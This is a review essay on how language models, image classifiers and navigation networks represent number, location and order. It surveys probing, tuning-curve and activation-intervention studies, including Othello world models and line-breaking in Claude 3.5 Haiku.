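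Cacioli checked two simpler explanations. The first was the number of digits, which accounted for 8–15% of the variation in the distances, compared with 55–63% for logarithmic size. The second was word frequency. A number's frequency falls as a power of its size, so the logarithm of its frequency is a straight-line function of the logarithm of its size. A model that arranged words by how common they are would therefore put numbers on a logarithmic scale even if it didn't represent their size. To test this, Cacioli chose 26 nouns with frequencies that matched the numbers'. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and hardly depended on frequency.

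The evidence that models place numbers at logarithmic distances is strong, but it is much weaker as evidence against digits and waves. Cacioli's list includes 17 numbers from 10 upwards, and the only one that doesn't end in zero is 15. Nearly all of them therefore sit at the same point on a circle for the last digit, which makes the three-coordinate code above look purely logarithmic. Cacioli also planned to search for waves only if his scales fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20. They fitted well, so he never ran the search. He acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions.

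### Durations and distances that models could not compare

Cacioli next tested whether the models obeyed Weber's law when choosing the larger of two quantities in different notations. Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 75% when one quantity was 5% larger to 89% when it was three times as large. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's accuracy also followed the ratio between the quantities. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but the difference between the quantities predicted its accuracy better than their ratio did. The hypothesis therefore failed, because the preregistered criterion required accuracy to follow the ratio in both Llama and Mistral.

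For durations and distances, both main models scored between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing, even though the spacing was just as logarithmic. Cacioli takes this as a sign that a model with orderly geometry won't necessarily do the task well.

The units make this hard to judge. Cacioli gave each duration and distance in whatever unit was natural, so a question might compare one year with 200 days. Equal amounts in different units did not have similar activations, and expressions with the same unit were closer together than expressions for the same amount. The models may therefore have failed at converting units rather than at comparing amounts. Cacioli anticipated this in his preregistered plan, which called for repeating the analysis with everything in seconds or metres. He did not run that version, arguing that the models were at chance anyway and that the geometry did not depend on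 it.

The second of those reasons is doubtful. Longer durations are usually expressed in larger units. If the activations encoded only the unit, with "minute" between "second" and "hour", the distances would still roughly follow a logarithmic scale, without any code for amounts. The country labels in Gurnee and Tegmark's world map raise the same problem, and a version of the test using a single unit would have addressed it here.

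Chance-level scores may also reflect the wording of the question. Mistral scored 50.0% on one test with ordinary digits because it favoured one answer position, yet both models scored above 97% on digit comparisons in another part of the study. The main task had also produced 50% in its preregistered wording, before Cacioli added the labels A and B and the models' standard chat format.

### Pushing activations along the number line

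To test whether the models use the logarithmic scale, Cacioli fitted a probe for the logarithm of the 26 numbers and took its direction as the number line. He then pushed activations along this line while the models compared quantities, and recorded how much the probability of their answers changed. For comparison, he pushed them in ten random directions. His first attempt used plain digits, which the models compared almost perfectly, and it failed the preregistered test. He repeated it with the harder comparisons as an exploratory analysis:

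| Model and layer | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest geometry) | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest geometry) | 2.29 times |

At Llama's layer 5, the push changed the answer's probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, and larger pushes had steadily larger effects. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the push had hardly more effect than a random one. The paper gives the change at layer 23 as 0.1 points in a table and 1.1 in the text, and only the second figure agrees with the ratio of 1.22. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest logarithmic spacing are not the ones the model uses to compare numbers. In Mistral, however, the two ratios are close, so the contrast comes mainly from Llama.

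The probe's direction is uncertain because, with 26 values and 4,096 dimensions, it fits perfectly at every layer, and so would many other directions. Cacioli did check that the activations' first principal component correlated with logarithmic size at more than 0.80. This uncertainty affects only the intervention, because the comparison of distances doesn't use a probe.

A push at a late layer might also fail because the model no longer uses the activations at the numbers. When Zhu and colleagues transplanted activations in Mistral, changes at the numbers had a large effect before layer 14, but after layer 20 only changes at the last token of the prompt did. If Cacioli pushed the activations at the numbers, layer 23 may have been too late, and the orderly spacing there could be left over from a code that the model used in earlier layers.

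### Numbers from ordinary text

A few months later, Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found no orderly line for numbers. Earlier work had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the running count of characters in a line of text along a curve in its activations, and they asked whether this result holds for other ordered properties. They tested two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B on the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. For each value of a property they averaged the activations, then measured how much of the variation among the averages lay along a single axis.

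| Property | Material | Best probe score on unseen tokens | Share on the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, 0–10 | Half synthetic, half real code | 53–57% correct | Over 90% |
| Table column, 0–8 | Synthetic tables | 98–99.6% correct | Over 90% |
| Indentation, 0–5 | Real code | About 94% correct | About half in Gemma |
| Order of magnitude, 0–8 | Web text | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 40–62% |

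Bassi and Tomar conclude that brackets and columns lie on clean lines, while numbers have no coherent layout even though a probe can decode their size. The averages for numbers needed four or five axes and showed no clear order along them. (Another of their tables has the share for numbers reaching 95% somewhere in Qwen3, which doesn't fit the range they give.)

One axis can account for most of the variation between averages even when they don't form an orderly line. In the smaller Gemma, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 stood well apart. If ten averages coincided exactly and the eleventh lay elsewhere, one axis would account for 100% of the variation, but position on that axis would not distinguish depth 2 from depth 9. The bracket probe also scored at least 99% on its training examples but little more than half that on new ones. The evidence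 is stronger for table columns, because the probe could tell all nine apart.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the part of an activation that lay along the top three axes with the corresponding part from a token with a different value. For columns in the smaller Gemma, this cut the probe's accuracy from 92% to 18%, while replacing three random directions changed almost nothing. The information the probe reads is therefore concentrated in those axes, but they point out that this doesn't show that the model's output depends on that information.

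They explain that a model can tell bracket depth and column from the token alone, but must understand the text to tell the size of a number. This seems backwards. The same opening bracket can occur at depth 1 or depth 7, so a model has to keep count to know its depth. Identifying a column also requires counting, unless the synthetic tables put recognisable words in each one. But the length of a number is usually directly visible.

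### How stimuli and labels could produce the difference

The sentences are a more likely cause. Cacioli put every number into the same five sentences, so their contribution was the same for all numbers and largely dropped out of the distances. In web text, numbers of different sizes tend to describe different things. Many four-digit numbers are years, and numbers in the millions are often populations or sums of money. The average activation for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 may therefore be close to the average activation for a year. Differences between years, prices and populations would spread over several axes, and there is no reason for them to follow numerical order.

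Bassi and Tomar's labels also matter. They give only each number's order of magnitude, so 10 and 99 share a label but 99 and 100 do not. Averaging over the numbers that share a label removes any code for the last digit. The ten digits are evenly spaced around their circle, so if they are equally common, their average is the centre of the circle, both for the numbers from 10 to 99 and for those from 100 to 999. A logarithmic line would survive this averaging, because the averages for tens, hundreds and thousands would still lie along it in order, so if there was such a line, something other than the coarse labels must have hidden it.

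Uneven data could have contributed to the noise. Bassi and Tomar had 4,000 training tokens for nine orders of magnitude, and if numbers in the hundreds of millions were rare, their average would have depended on a few examples. Tokenization could also have added noise. When a model reads digit by digit, the first digit of 4,000,000 doesn't indicate that the number will be large, so if any labels fell on early digits, they would have made the averages less accurate.

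The two studies also used different tests. Cacioli tested whether distances came in the right order, and Bassi and Tomar tested whether the averages lay along a straight axis. A curved line can pass the first test and fail the second, as the arch of years in Karkada and colleagues' theory would. AlQuabeh and colleagues' first component accounted for only 31–60% of the variation among numbers, about the same as Bassi and Tomar's, but it still put the numbers in nearly the right order in most models. The lack of order in Bassi and Tomar's results is therefore stronger evidence against a straight axis than the low share of variation is. Because the studies had no models in common, some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

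A model's number code can still be detected when numbers appear in ordinary sentences. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, recorded activations for numbers below 1,000 in sentences about times, sums, medicine and cooking. In most tests across six models, probes built from waves identified the exact number more than 90% of the time, even though they had never seen the numbers being tested. The main exceptions were the first and last layers. Such a probe can pick out the waves and ignore the sentence's topic, whereas an average over sentences includes the topic.

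Štefánik and colleagues also found that probes fitted on ordinary sentences worked on both ordinary sentences and bare arithmetic, but probes fitted on bare arithmetic did much worse on ordinary sentences. Cacioli's logarithmic distances come from five artificial sentences, so they may not carry over to ordinary text either. Measuring the distances between the same numbers in the same models, with both artificial and ordinary sentences, would show whether they do.

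## Units tuned to number and location in vision and navigation networks

Probes and distance comparisons use a whole activation, whereas neuroscientists more often start with a single cell. They show an animal many stimuli, record how strongly the cell fires for each, and plot the results against a property of the stimuli, such as the number of dots on a screen. A cell whose plot has a clear peak is *tuned* to that property, and the value at the peak is its preferred value. The same method works for artificial networks, with a *unit* (one of the numbers that a layer computes) in place of the cell. Gurnee and Tegmark's neurons for latitude and date in Llama-2 are units of this kind, although the researchers used a probe to find them.

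A *number-selective* unit responds most strongly to a particular number of objects, whatever their size or arrangement. *Place cells*, in the brain's hippocampus, fire when an animal is in one or a few particular places. *Grid cells*, in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, fire at many places, which together form a triangular lattice across the floor. (Neuroscientists have also looked for grid-like signals in people thinking about concepts that have no physical position.)

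### Number detectors in an image classifier

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network on about 1.2 million photographs to classify the main object in each into one of 1,000 categories. It classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly, and it was not trained to count. The network is *convolutional*, meaning it slides small filters across the image, and each unit holds the response of one filter at one position. The last layer before the classification stage has 768 filters at 49 positions, or 37,632 units.

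They then recorded these units' responses to 336 images of 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 items. If every dot is the same size, 30 dots cover 30 times as much of the image as one dot, so a unit that responds to total brightness will seem to respond to number. The researchers therefore used three sets of images. In the standard set, the dots had a radius of about 7 pixels. In the second, the dots' total area was always 1,200 pixels and the average distance between them was nearly constant. In the third, the items' shapes varied, and when there were more than four items, they always filled the same pentagonal outline.

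No single set rules out every shortcut. When the total area is fixed, a lone dot has a radius of about 20 pixels and each of 30 dots has a radius of less than 4, so a unit could appear to detect large numbers by responding to small dots. The standard set would reveal such a unit, because dot size there doesn't depend on number.

For each unit, Nasr and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether average responses differ between groups by more than chance would explain. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) but not between the sets of images, and the effect of number did not differ significantly from set to set. They found 3,601 such units, or 9.6% of those tested. About 78% of these preferred six items or fewer.

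The tuning curves resembled those of neurons in monkeys. They grew wider as the preferred number rose, but their widths were nearly constant on a logarithmic scale, as Weber's law would suggest. Square-root and cube-root scales fitted the curves about as well as a logarithmic one, so the result supports a compressed number scale but doesn't establish its exact formula.

To test whether the units carried enough information for a task, the researchers fed the units' responses into a small second network and trained it to judge whether two images showed the same number of items. It was right 81% of the time on new images, where guessing would give 50%. When it was wrong, the units' response to their preferred number was 91% of its level on correct trials. Number can therefore be decoded from the units, but this doesn't show that the image classifier uses it, because the judgements came from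 a second network that the researchers had trained to make them.

### The same tuning without training

Nasr and colleagues concluded that number selectivity can arise simply as a by-product of exposure to natural images. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, found that this exposure was not necessary. In an untrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, they found number-selective units that could support comparisons of number. An earlier conference abstract from the group, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, describes one way to make such a network. They shuffled the filter weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet, which keeps the same weights but destroys the patterns that training gave them.

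Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, repeated the comparison with AlexNet. The share of units tuned to number was 7.7% without training and 5.7% after training on photographs. A linear classifier picking the image with more dots scored 84.5% on the untrained network and 85.4% on the trained one. But training sharpened the tuning, raising a selectivity index from 0.569 to 0.948.

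Random weights can produce a preferred number because some units respond more as dots are added and others respond less. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarises the proposed explanation as a weighted sum of such units. With invented responses:

| Number of dots | 1 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Falling unit | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
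| Sum | 10 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Sum minus a threshold of 10 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A unit in the next layer that adds the two responses and subtracts the threshold prefers four dots, although neither of its inputs does. This works only if the response curves bend, because two straight lines add up to another straight line. With tens of thousands of randomly weighted units, some will combine suitable inputs by chance.

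This seems to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' finding that tuning was almost unchanged after they removed the steadily rising and falling units from their network. But they removed only number-selective units that preferred 1 or 30 and whose responses fitted a straight line with an R² above 0.5. If a unit's response to the number n is 1/n, the best straight line through its responses to their 16 numbers has an R² of only about 0.46. They would therefore have kept this steadily falling unit and counted it as tuned to 1. They would also have kept any rising unit whose response depended on dot size.

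The presence of number-selective units in untrained networks contradicts the claim that learning to recognise objects creates number selectivity. It is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' broader suggestion that the layout of a visual system may be enough to produce a rough sense of number. It may even strengthen that suggestion, since newborn animals can also tell numbers apart before they have seen much. Studies of single units therefore need an untrained network for comparison as much as studies of probes do, where Hewitt and Liang found that random weights gave most of the accuracy.

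### How pure is the tuning?

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected to the original study on statistical grounds. That study used seven images for each combination of number and set. When they used 20, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They also found that 12.8% of the units in an untrained network passed the original test. They concluded that the number detectors were an artefact of testing so many units with so few images.

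Chance alone can't easily explain the original figure, however. If no unit responded to number, a threshold of 0.01 would let through about 1% of them, or 376 rather than 3,601. The decline more likely comes from the rest of the criterion, which passes a unit only if the test *fails* to detect an effect of the image set. With more images, the test can detect very small effects, so it removes units that respond to number but also, slightly, to the size or shape of the dots. On this reading, Zhang and Wu disproved only the claim that the units respond to number alone.

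Units can meet that stricter standard. In a network of the same design trained to name the number of dots, about 60% of units still passed with 100 images per combination. But this network's handling of number depended on appearance, as its accuracy fell from 95.6% on images like those in training to 64.2% when dot sizes varied by 50% more.

In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) treated the same problem as a matter of degree. They gave people and networks the same comparison task, with images chosen so they could measure how much area, density and other non-numerical features contributed to each choice. This avoids using a significance threshold to classify every unit as selective or not.

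Dots on a plain background also let the network skip a difficult step, because the objects are already separate. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports a difference between trained and untrained versions of AlexNet on photographs of real scenes, and suggests that training helps because the network learns to separate objects from their background. So the claim that training is unnecessary may hold only for very simple images.

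### When number and proportion disagree

Cho and colleagues looked for an ability that training improves even on images of dots. They showed networks images of black and white dots and trained a linear classifier on the activations to choose the image with the higher proportion of white dots. This is hard when the other image has more white dots. Three out of four, for example, is a higher proportion than five out of ten but a smaller number. Young children do little better than chance on such pairs, and older children do better. The untrained AlexNet scored 49.9% on these pairs, and the trained one scored 60.6%.

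To explain this, the researchers found the directions in activation space along which number and proportion each varied, and measured the smallest angle between the two sets. An angle of 0° means the two codes share a direction, and 90° means they are independent. Training on photographs increased the angle in all 12 types of network they tested. It also reduced the overlap between the clouds of activations for different combinations of number and proportion.

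They then changed these two properties directly in the activations of trained networks. Increasing the overlap made both quantities harder to decode. Changing the angle by up to 15° hardly affected decoding, but it changed how much deleting one quantity's directions impaired decoding of the other. Two networks can therefore have the same probe score even if one keeps number and proportion separate and the other mixes them. Because these interventions test what an outside decoder can recover and not the network's own output, they don't show whether the network uses either code.

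The geometry also doesn't fully predict performance. A network trained on images of random noise scored 72.5% on the conflicting pairs, better than the network trained on photographs, despite having far more overlap. But it did poorly on the pairs where number and proportion agreed (52.3% against 78.9%), which suggests that it tended to choose the image with fewer white dots rather than encoding proportion well.

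Natural images were not necessary for separating the two codes, despite the paper's title. Training without labels separated them more when the images were computer-generated geometric patterns than when they were photographs. But training on photographs with shuffled labels left the codes less separate than in an untrained network. The separation seems to depend on whether the training images and task have enough structure to learn.

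Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still make mistakes when counting, even though their visual layers encode number. The probing experiments in *NumerosityVLM* (2026) recovered number from the early layers of the image encoder in both strong and weak models. The differences appeared later, in the language layers, where weaker models lost the information rapidly towards the output. All the models tended to underestimate numbers above 50. The early dispute over whether number-selective units exist has given way to questions about how well networks separate number from other quantities and whether that information affects their answers. An experiment in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* is relevant to the second question, because removing the units tuned to zero specifically impaired judgements of zero.

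### How grid cells keep track of movement

To test whether units are tuned to location, researchers move an animal or simulated agent around an arena, divide the floor into small squares, and average each unit's activity in each square. A standard *grid score* measures whether the resulting map looks the same when rotated by 60°, as a triangular lattice does, but different when rotated by 30°.

Neuroscientists link grid cells to *path integration*, working out one's position by adding up one's movements. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain why a repeating code suits this task. Place cells make updating easy, since a step north from one cell's place always leads to the same next cell, but covering a large area takes a great many cells. Grid cells come in *modules*, groups of cells that share a spacing and orientation but have lattices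 shifted relative to each other.

Modules can give every position its own code with fewer cells than positions. Suppose a corridor has 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, and one module has three cells that repeat every three positions, while another has four that repeat every four. If the cells in each module are also numbered from 0, position 7 activates cell 1 of the small module and cell 3 of the large one, the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. A step to the right shifts the active cell in each module by one, returning to 0 after the last cell, so the code becomes 2 and 0, which is position 8. The same rule applies at every position, and the seven cells give all 12 positions different codes. The waves that Kadlčík and colleagues found in language models' number vectors combine several periods in a similar way.

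### Grid patterns and the choice of target

Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a network to track its own movement, as part of a larger system that learned to navigate, and found units with somewhat grid-like maps. Around the same time, Cueva and Wei found grid-like units in a simpler network, though many of the lattices were square. These results suggested that training a network on path integration is enough to produce grid cells, which would explain why brains have them.

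Sorscher and colleagues questioned Banino's evidence, arguing that the units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. They trained networks of their own that produced clearer hexagonal patterns. What the network had to output was important. In a typical experiment, it receives a starting position and a series of velocities, and must produce the activity of simulated place cells. Sorscher and colleagues gave each place cell a *difference-of-Gaussians* response, a narrow bump minus a broader one:

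f(d) = α₁ exp(−d²/2σ₁²) − α₂ exp(−d²/2σ₂²)

Here d is the distance from the cell's centre, and σ₂ is larger than σ₁. The subtraction leaves a ring of negative values around the bump.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and targets. Most learned to path-integrate to within 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide, but few developed grids, even though a network counted as having them if just one unit had a grid score above 0.8. No grids emerged when the target was a pair of coordinates or an ordinary bump. Grids emerged when the target was a particular version of the difference of two bumps, and the width of those bumps determined the grid spacing. Individual networks almost always had a single grid module, whereas brains have several.

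A short calculation shows why the target matters so much. A wave of frequency k appears in an ordinary bump with a strength proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2), which is greatest for the longest waves, so no particular spacing stands out. If the two bumps have equal volume, their difference contains each wave with a strength proportional to

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is zero at k = 0, rises to a peak and falls again. With widths of 10 and 20 cm, the strongest waves are about 65 cm long, and doubling both widths doubles their length. By choosing the widths, the researcher therefore sets the preferred spacing of a network trained to reproduce these waves. Requiring the units' activity to be non-negative then favours hexagonal lattices over square ones.

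Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer and Fiete's side replied. In one reply, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintained that such networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration. Part of their argument was that grids require finely tuned settings. A small share of successes in a sweep doesn't settle this, because the share depends on which settings the sweep includes, and Sorscher's theory predicts grids only for some targets. Dorrell and Whittington add that a brain could happen to have the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues' dense search inside the region where the theory predicts grids is more damaging. Only one run in 1,086 had better grid scores than the networks with the favoured target, and two other runs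 that differed from it only in their random starting point did not.

Dorrell and Whittington consider the shape of the target a bigger problem than the fine-tuning, because ordinary bumps fit real place cells better than bumps with a negative ring. This makes it hard to argue that Sorscher's networks explain why brains have grid cells.

### What path integration contributes

The critics' result doesn't make path integration irrelevant. Dorrell and Whittington compare models by what each one has to do:

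| Requirement on the code | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Represent position efficiently, with nearby places alike | Place cells |
| Represent position, with one length scale favoured | Hexagonal grids in two orientations, 30° apart |
| The same, plus path integration | One module of aligned grids |
| Path integration, plus no reward for separating places that are already distinct | Several modules of aligned grids |

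An aligned module is a poor choice if the only goal is to store position, because when one of its cells responds the same way at two places, so do all the others. Its advantage is that the same step always changes the module's activity in the same way. Path integration therefore explains the alignment but not the hexagons, so each side of the dispute is partly right.

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models of this kind in which several modules emerge without being built in, one by Dorrell and colleagues and one by Schaeffer's group, which added further training objectives to path integration to get this result. They think the field largely agrees that grid cells are an efficient code for position that supports path integration, but they are partly judging their own theory.

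Grid units may also play no part in a network's computation. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard path-integrating networks in which units with striped maps performed the computation, and the networks could still track position without their grid units. In animals, however, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact impaired path integration. A network can thus match the brain's tuning curves but solve the same task by a different mechanism, and only removing the units reveals this.

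Other models are designed to produce grids with less help from the target. Dorrell and Whittington describe path-integrating networks that must also keep distances between activations in line with distances in the arena. These networks develop one module of aligned hexagonal grids. But such objectives can bring back the original problem. In a related model that Dorrell and Whittington analyse, the objective preserves distances only within a chosen range, and that range sets the grid's spacing.

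*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) drops the simulated place cells. Its network predicts the next sensory observation from distorted earlier observations and signals about its own movement, and it develops both place and grid cells. It also reproduces several findings from animals, such as place cells appearing before grid cells during development. The network still has a built-in constraint that each unit must be either excitatory or inhibitory, as most real neurons are. Unlike a difference of Gaussians, this constraint has a biological justification that doesn't depend on its producing grid cells.

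## Changing an internal code to see whether the output follows

Researchers run an *intervention* to test whether a network uses a code that a probe or tuning curve has revealed. They change part of an activation while the model processes its input, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with what the edited code predicts. Researchers have run such experiments for location, quantity and order. The most convincing ones use narrow tasks, such as a board game, where the researcher can work out exactly what the output should become.

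### Removing, pushing and swapping

Suppose a model stores latitude as a position along one direction in its activations, w, which has length 1. To decide whether Oslo or Rome is farther north, it compares the two positions. If h is the activation for Oslo, its position is the inner product h · w, say 60, and Rome's is 42. A researcher could edit these activations by ablation, steering or swapping:

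| Method | Edited activation | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Ablation* removes the latitude of both cities | h − (h · w)w, and the same for Rome | A guess, because both cities are now at 0 |
| *Steering* pushes Oslo south by α | h − αw | Rome, once α is more than 18 |
| *Swapping* gives Oslo the latitude of Cairo, whose activation is g | h − (h · w)w + (g · w)w | Rome, because Oslo is now at 30 |

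Ablating a direction can show only that the model's output depends on something in that direction. Steering and swapping change the code's content, so the researcher can check whether the output matches the new content.

Any large enough edit will disturb a network, so researchers repeat the edit with random directions of equal length. This is a fairly weak control, because almost any direction that matters to the model will have a larger effect than a random one. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any particular direction, so a push that would move Oslo 20 degrees along the latitude direction would move it only about a third of a degree if aimed at random. A push towards "cold climate" might also change the output more than a random push, even though that direction represents climate rather than latitude.

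Edits of several sizes, with a predicted direction of change, are more informative. In the example, a push of 10 should leave the answer at Oslo, a push of about 18 should switch it to Rome, and a push in the opposite direction should raise the model's confidence in Oslo. An edit that only damaged the model would tend to lower its confidence in either direction. Answers to unrelated questions should stay the same, as Harding's conditions require.

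If an edit has no effect, the model may still use the code. Later layers may recover the original value from tokens or layers that the edit did not touch. The edit may also come too late, which is perhaps what happened when Cacioli pushed at a late layer of Llama. Or the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction. If the months lie on a circle, a straight push from January towards July passes through the centre, which does not correspond to any month.

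A successful edit can also mislead. Bassi and Tomar cite a warning that swapping part of an activation can trigger parallel pathways, so an effect on the output doesn't guarantee that the model normally produces its output that way. Their own swaps measured only a probe's accuracy.

### Editing an Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares such as C4, and the network learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A second network, trained on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

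In Othello, a player must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. If a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order, Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row. Changing one disc's colour can therefore change which moves are legal, so the game is a good test of whether the network uses a record of the board.

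Li and colleagues first fitted small neural networks as probes for the contents of each square: empty, black or white. The error was 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They then held the probe fixed and adjusted the activation instead:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is a board with one disc changed. Repeating this step moves the activation until the probe decodes the altered board.

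Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, presumably because attention brought in information from layers and moves that the edit had not changed. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at each later layer, and after a few repetitions it persisted. A researcher who had edited only one layer could have concluded that the network's output did not depend on its record of the board.

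To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board and took the same number of the network's top predictions. They then added the number of illegal moves among those predictions to the number of legal moves missing from them. Each illegal prediction takes the place of a legal move, so it counts as two errors, and an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 boards. Half of their 2,000 test cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so the network can't have learned the right moves for them from games containing those boards. The edits worked at least as well on these boards as on the others.

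Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler edit works. Li and colleagues' linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network instead tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a weighted sum that is right for black on odd moves is wrong on even ones. Linear probes trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Nanda and colleagues then changed the network's representation of a disc by adding the probe's direction to the activation at each layer.

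| Edit | Average errors with no edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, possible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, impossible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

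Both groups compare their edits with no edit rather than with random edits. The lack of a random comparison matters little here, because a random edit is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a different board. Li and colleagues also measured how much each square affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the predicted move legal.

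The network can also choose moves without using its record of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But the network still uses the record at that stage, since editing it changed the moves, as the last row of the table shows.

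These edits show that the network uses information about what is on each square, but not that it uses a map, because the probes treat the board as 64 separate squares and nobody edited the relations between them. When Li and colleagues plotted their probes' weights, neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, but the weights of probes fitted to an untrained network also formed a jumbled version of the grid. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard report that seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, learn similar features for the board. This extends the decoding result to more models but doesn't show whether they use those features.

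### A walk on a four-by-four grid

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, by Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), studies relations between places. They trained networks with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on walks around a grid of 16 points. Each point had a random two-letter name, and a walk looked like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names changed with every grid, so a network had to work out each layout from the walk.

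One network learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second learned to output the shortest path between two points, given a walk that visited every point once as context. A third started as a copy of the second and was trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the context.

The network trained on random walks performed best on larger grids, making a valid next step 98.3% of the time on a five-by-five grid. The first shortest-path network was perfect on its own task but scored 3.6% on paths across a five-by-five grid, which require four steps in the same direction. The third network averaged 42.2% on five-by-five grids.

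In the random-walk network, a linear probe for a point's two coordinates reached an R² of 0.93 at layer 8, up from 0.15 at layer 1. To find out when the network no longer needed the walk's directions, Baumgartner and colleagues zeroed the activations of every direction word except the last at the input to a chosen layer, leaving the point names unchanged. The network then had to complete a loop, such as north, west, south and east, by naming the starting point.

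For loops of 4 to 12 steps, erasing the directions at early layers left accuracy close to zero, while erasing them at layer 8 or later left it at 100%. By layer 8, the network had evidently copied the necessary information to other tokens. For loops of two steps, one out and one back, accuracy recovered fully by layer 2. In these loops the network only has to output the point it has just left, and several attention heads in layer 1 attended to that point.

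The ablation doesn't establish Baumgartner and colleagues' conclusion that the network builds a self-sufficient coordinate system. The activations at the point names could instead hold pairwise links, such as "cd is east of ab", which would also survive the loss of the direction words. The probe's score favours coordinates, but Baumgartner and colleagues never edited the coordinates. If they moved a point's decoded position one place east, a network that uses coordinates should name the points around the new position.

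They did run one swap that tests how the network uses direction. They took the output of layer 1's attention at a direction word in one walk and put it into a second walk with a different direction. In 97.4% of trials, the network named the point that lay in the first walk's direction from the second walk's current point. In 2.2%, it gave the first walk's answer instead. (The paper gives the number of trials as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another.) This is good evidence for a general instruction such as "go north", which the network can apply at any point. But following a link called "north" would give the same result, so this isn't evidence for a map.

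In the shortest-path networks, accuracy recovered only gradually as the ablation moved to later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that training on exploration produces a map, while goal-directed training produces a network that continually relies on the directions. However, they tested the random-walk network on loops and the others on shortest paths, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Giving every network the same test would separate the effect of training from the effect of the task.

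### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a language model uses a quantity, the character count that Bassi and Tomar took as their starting point. It studied text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, where a line must break before any word that would not fit. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the current line's length, the maximum line length and whether the next word will fit.

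In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more including the space, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

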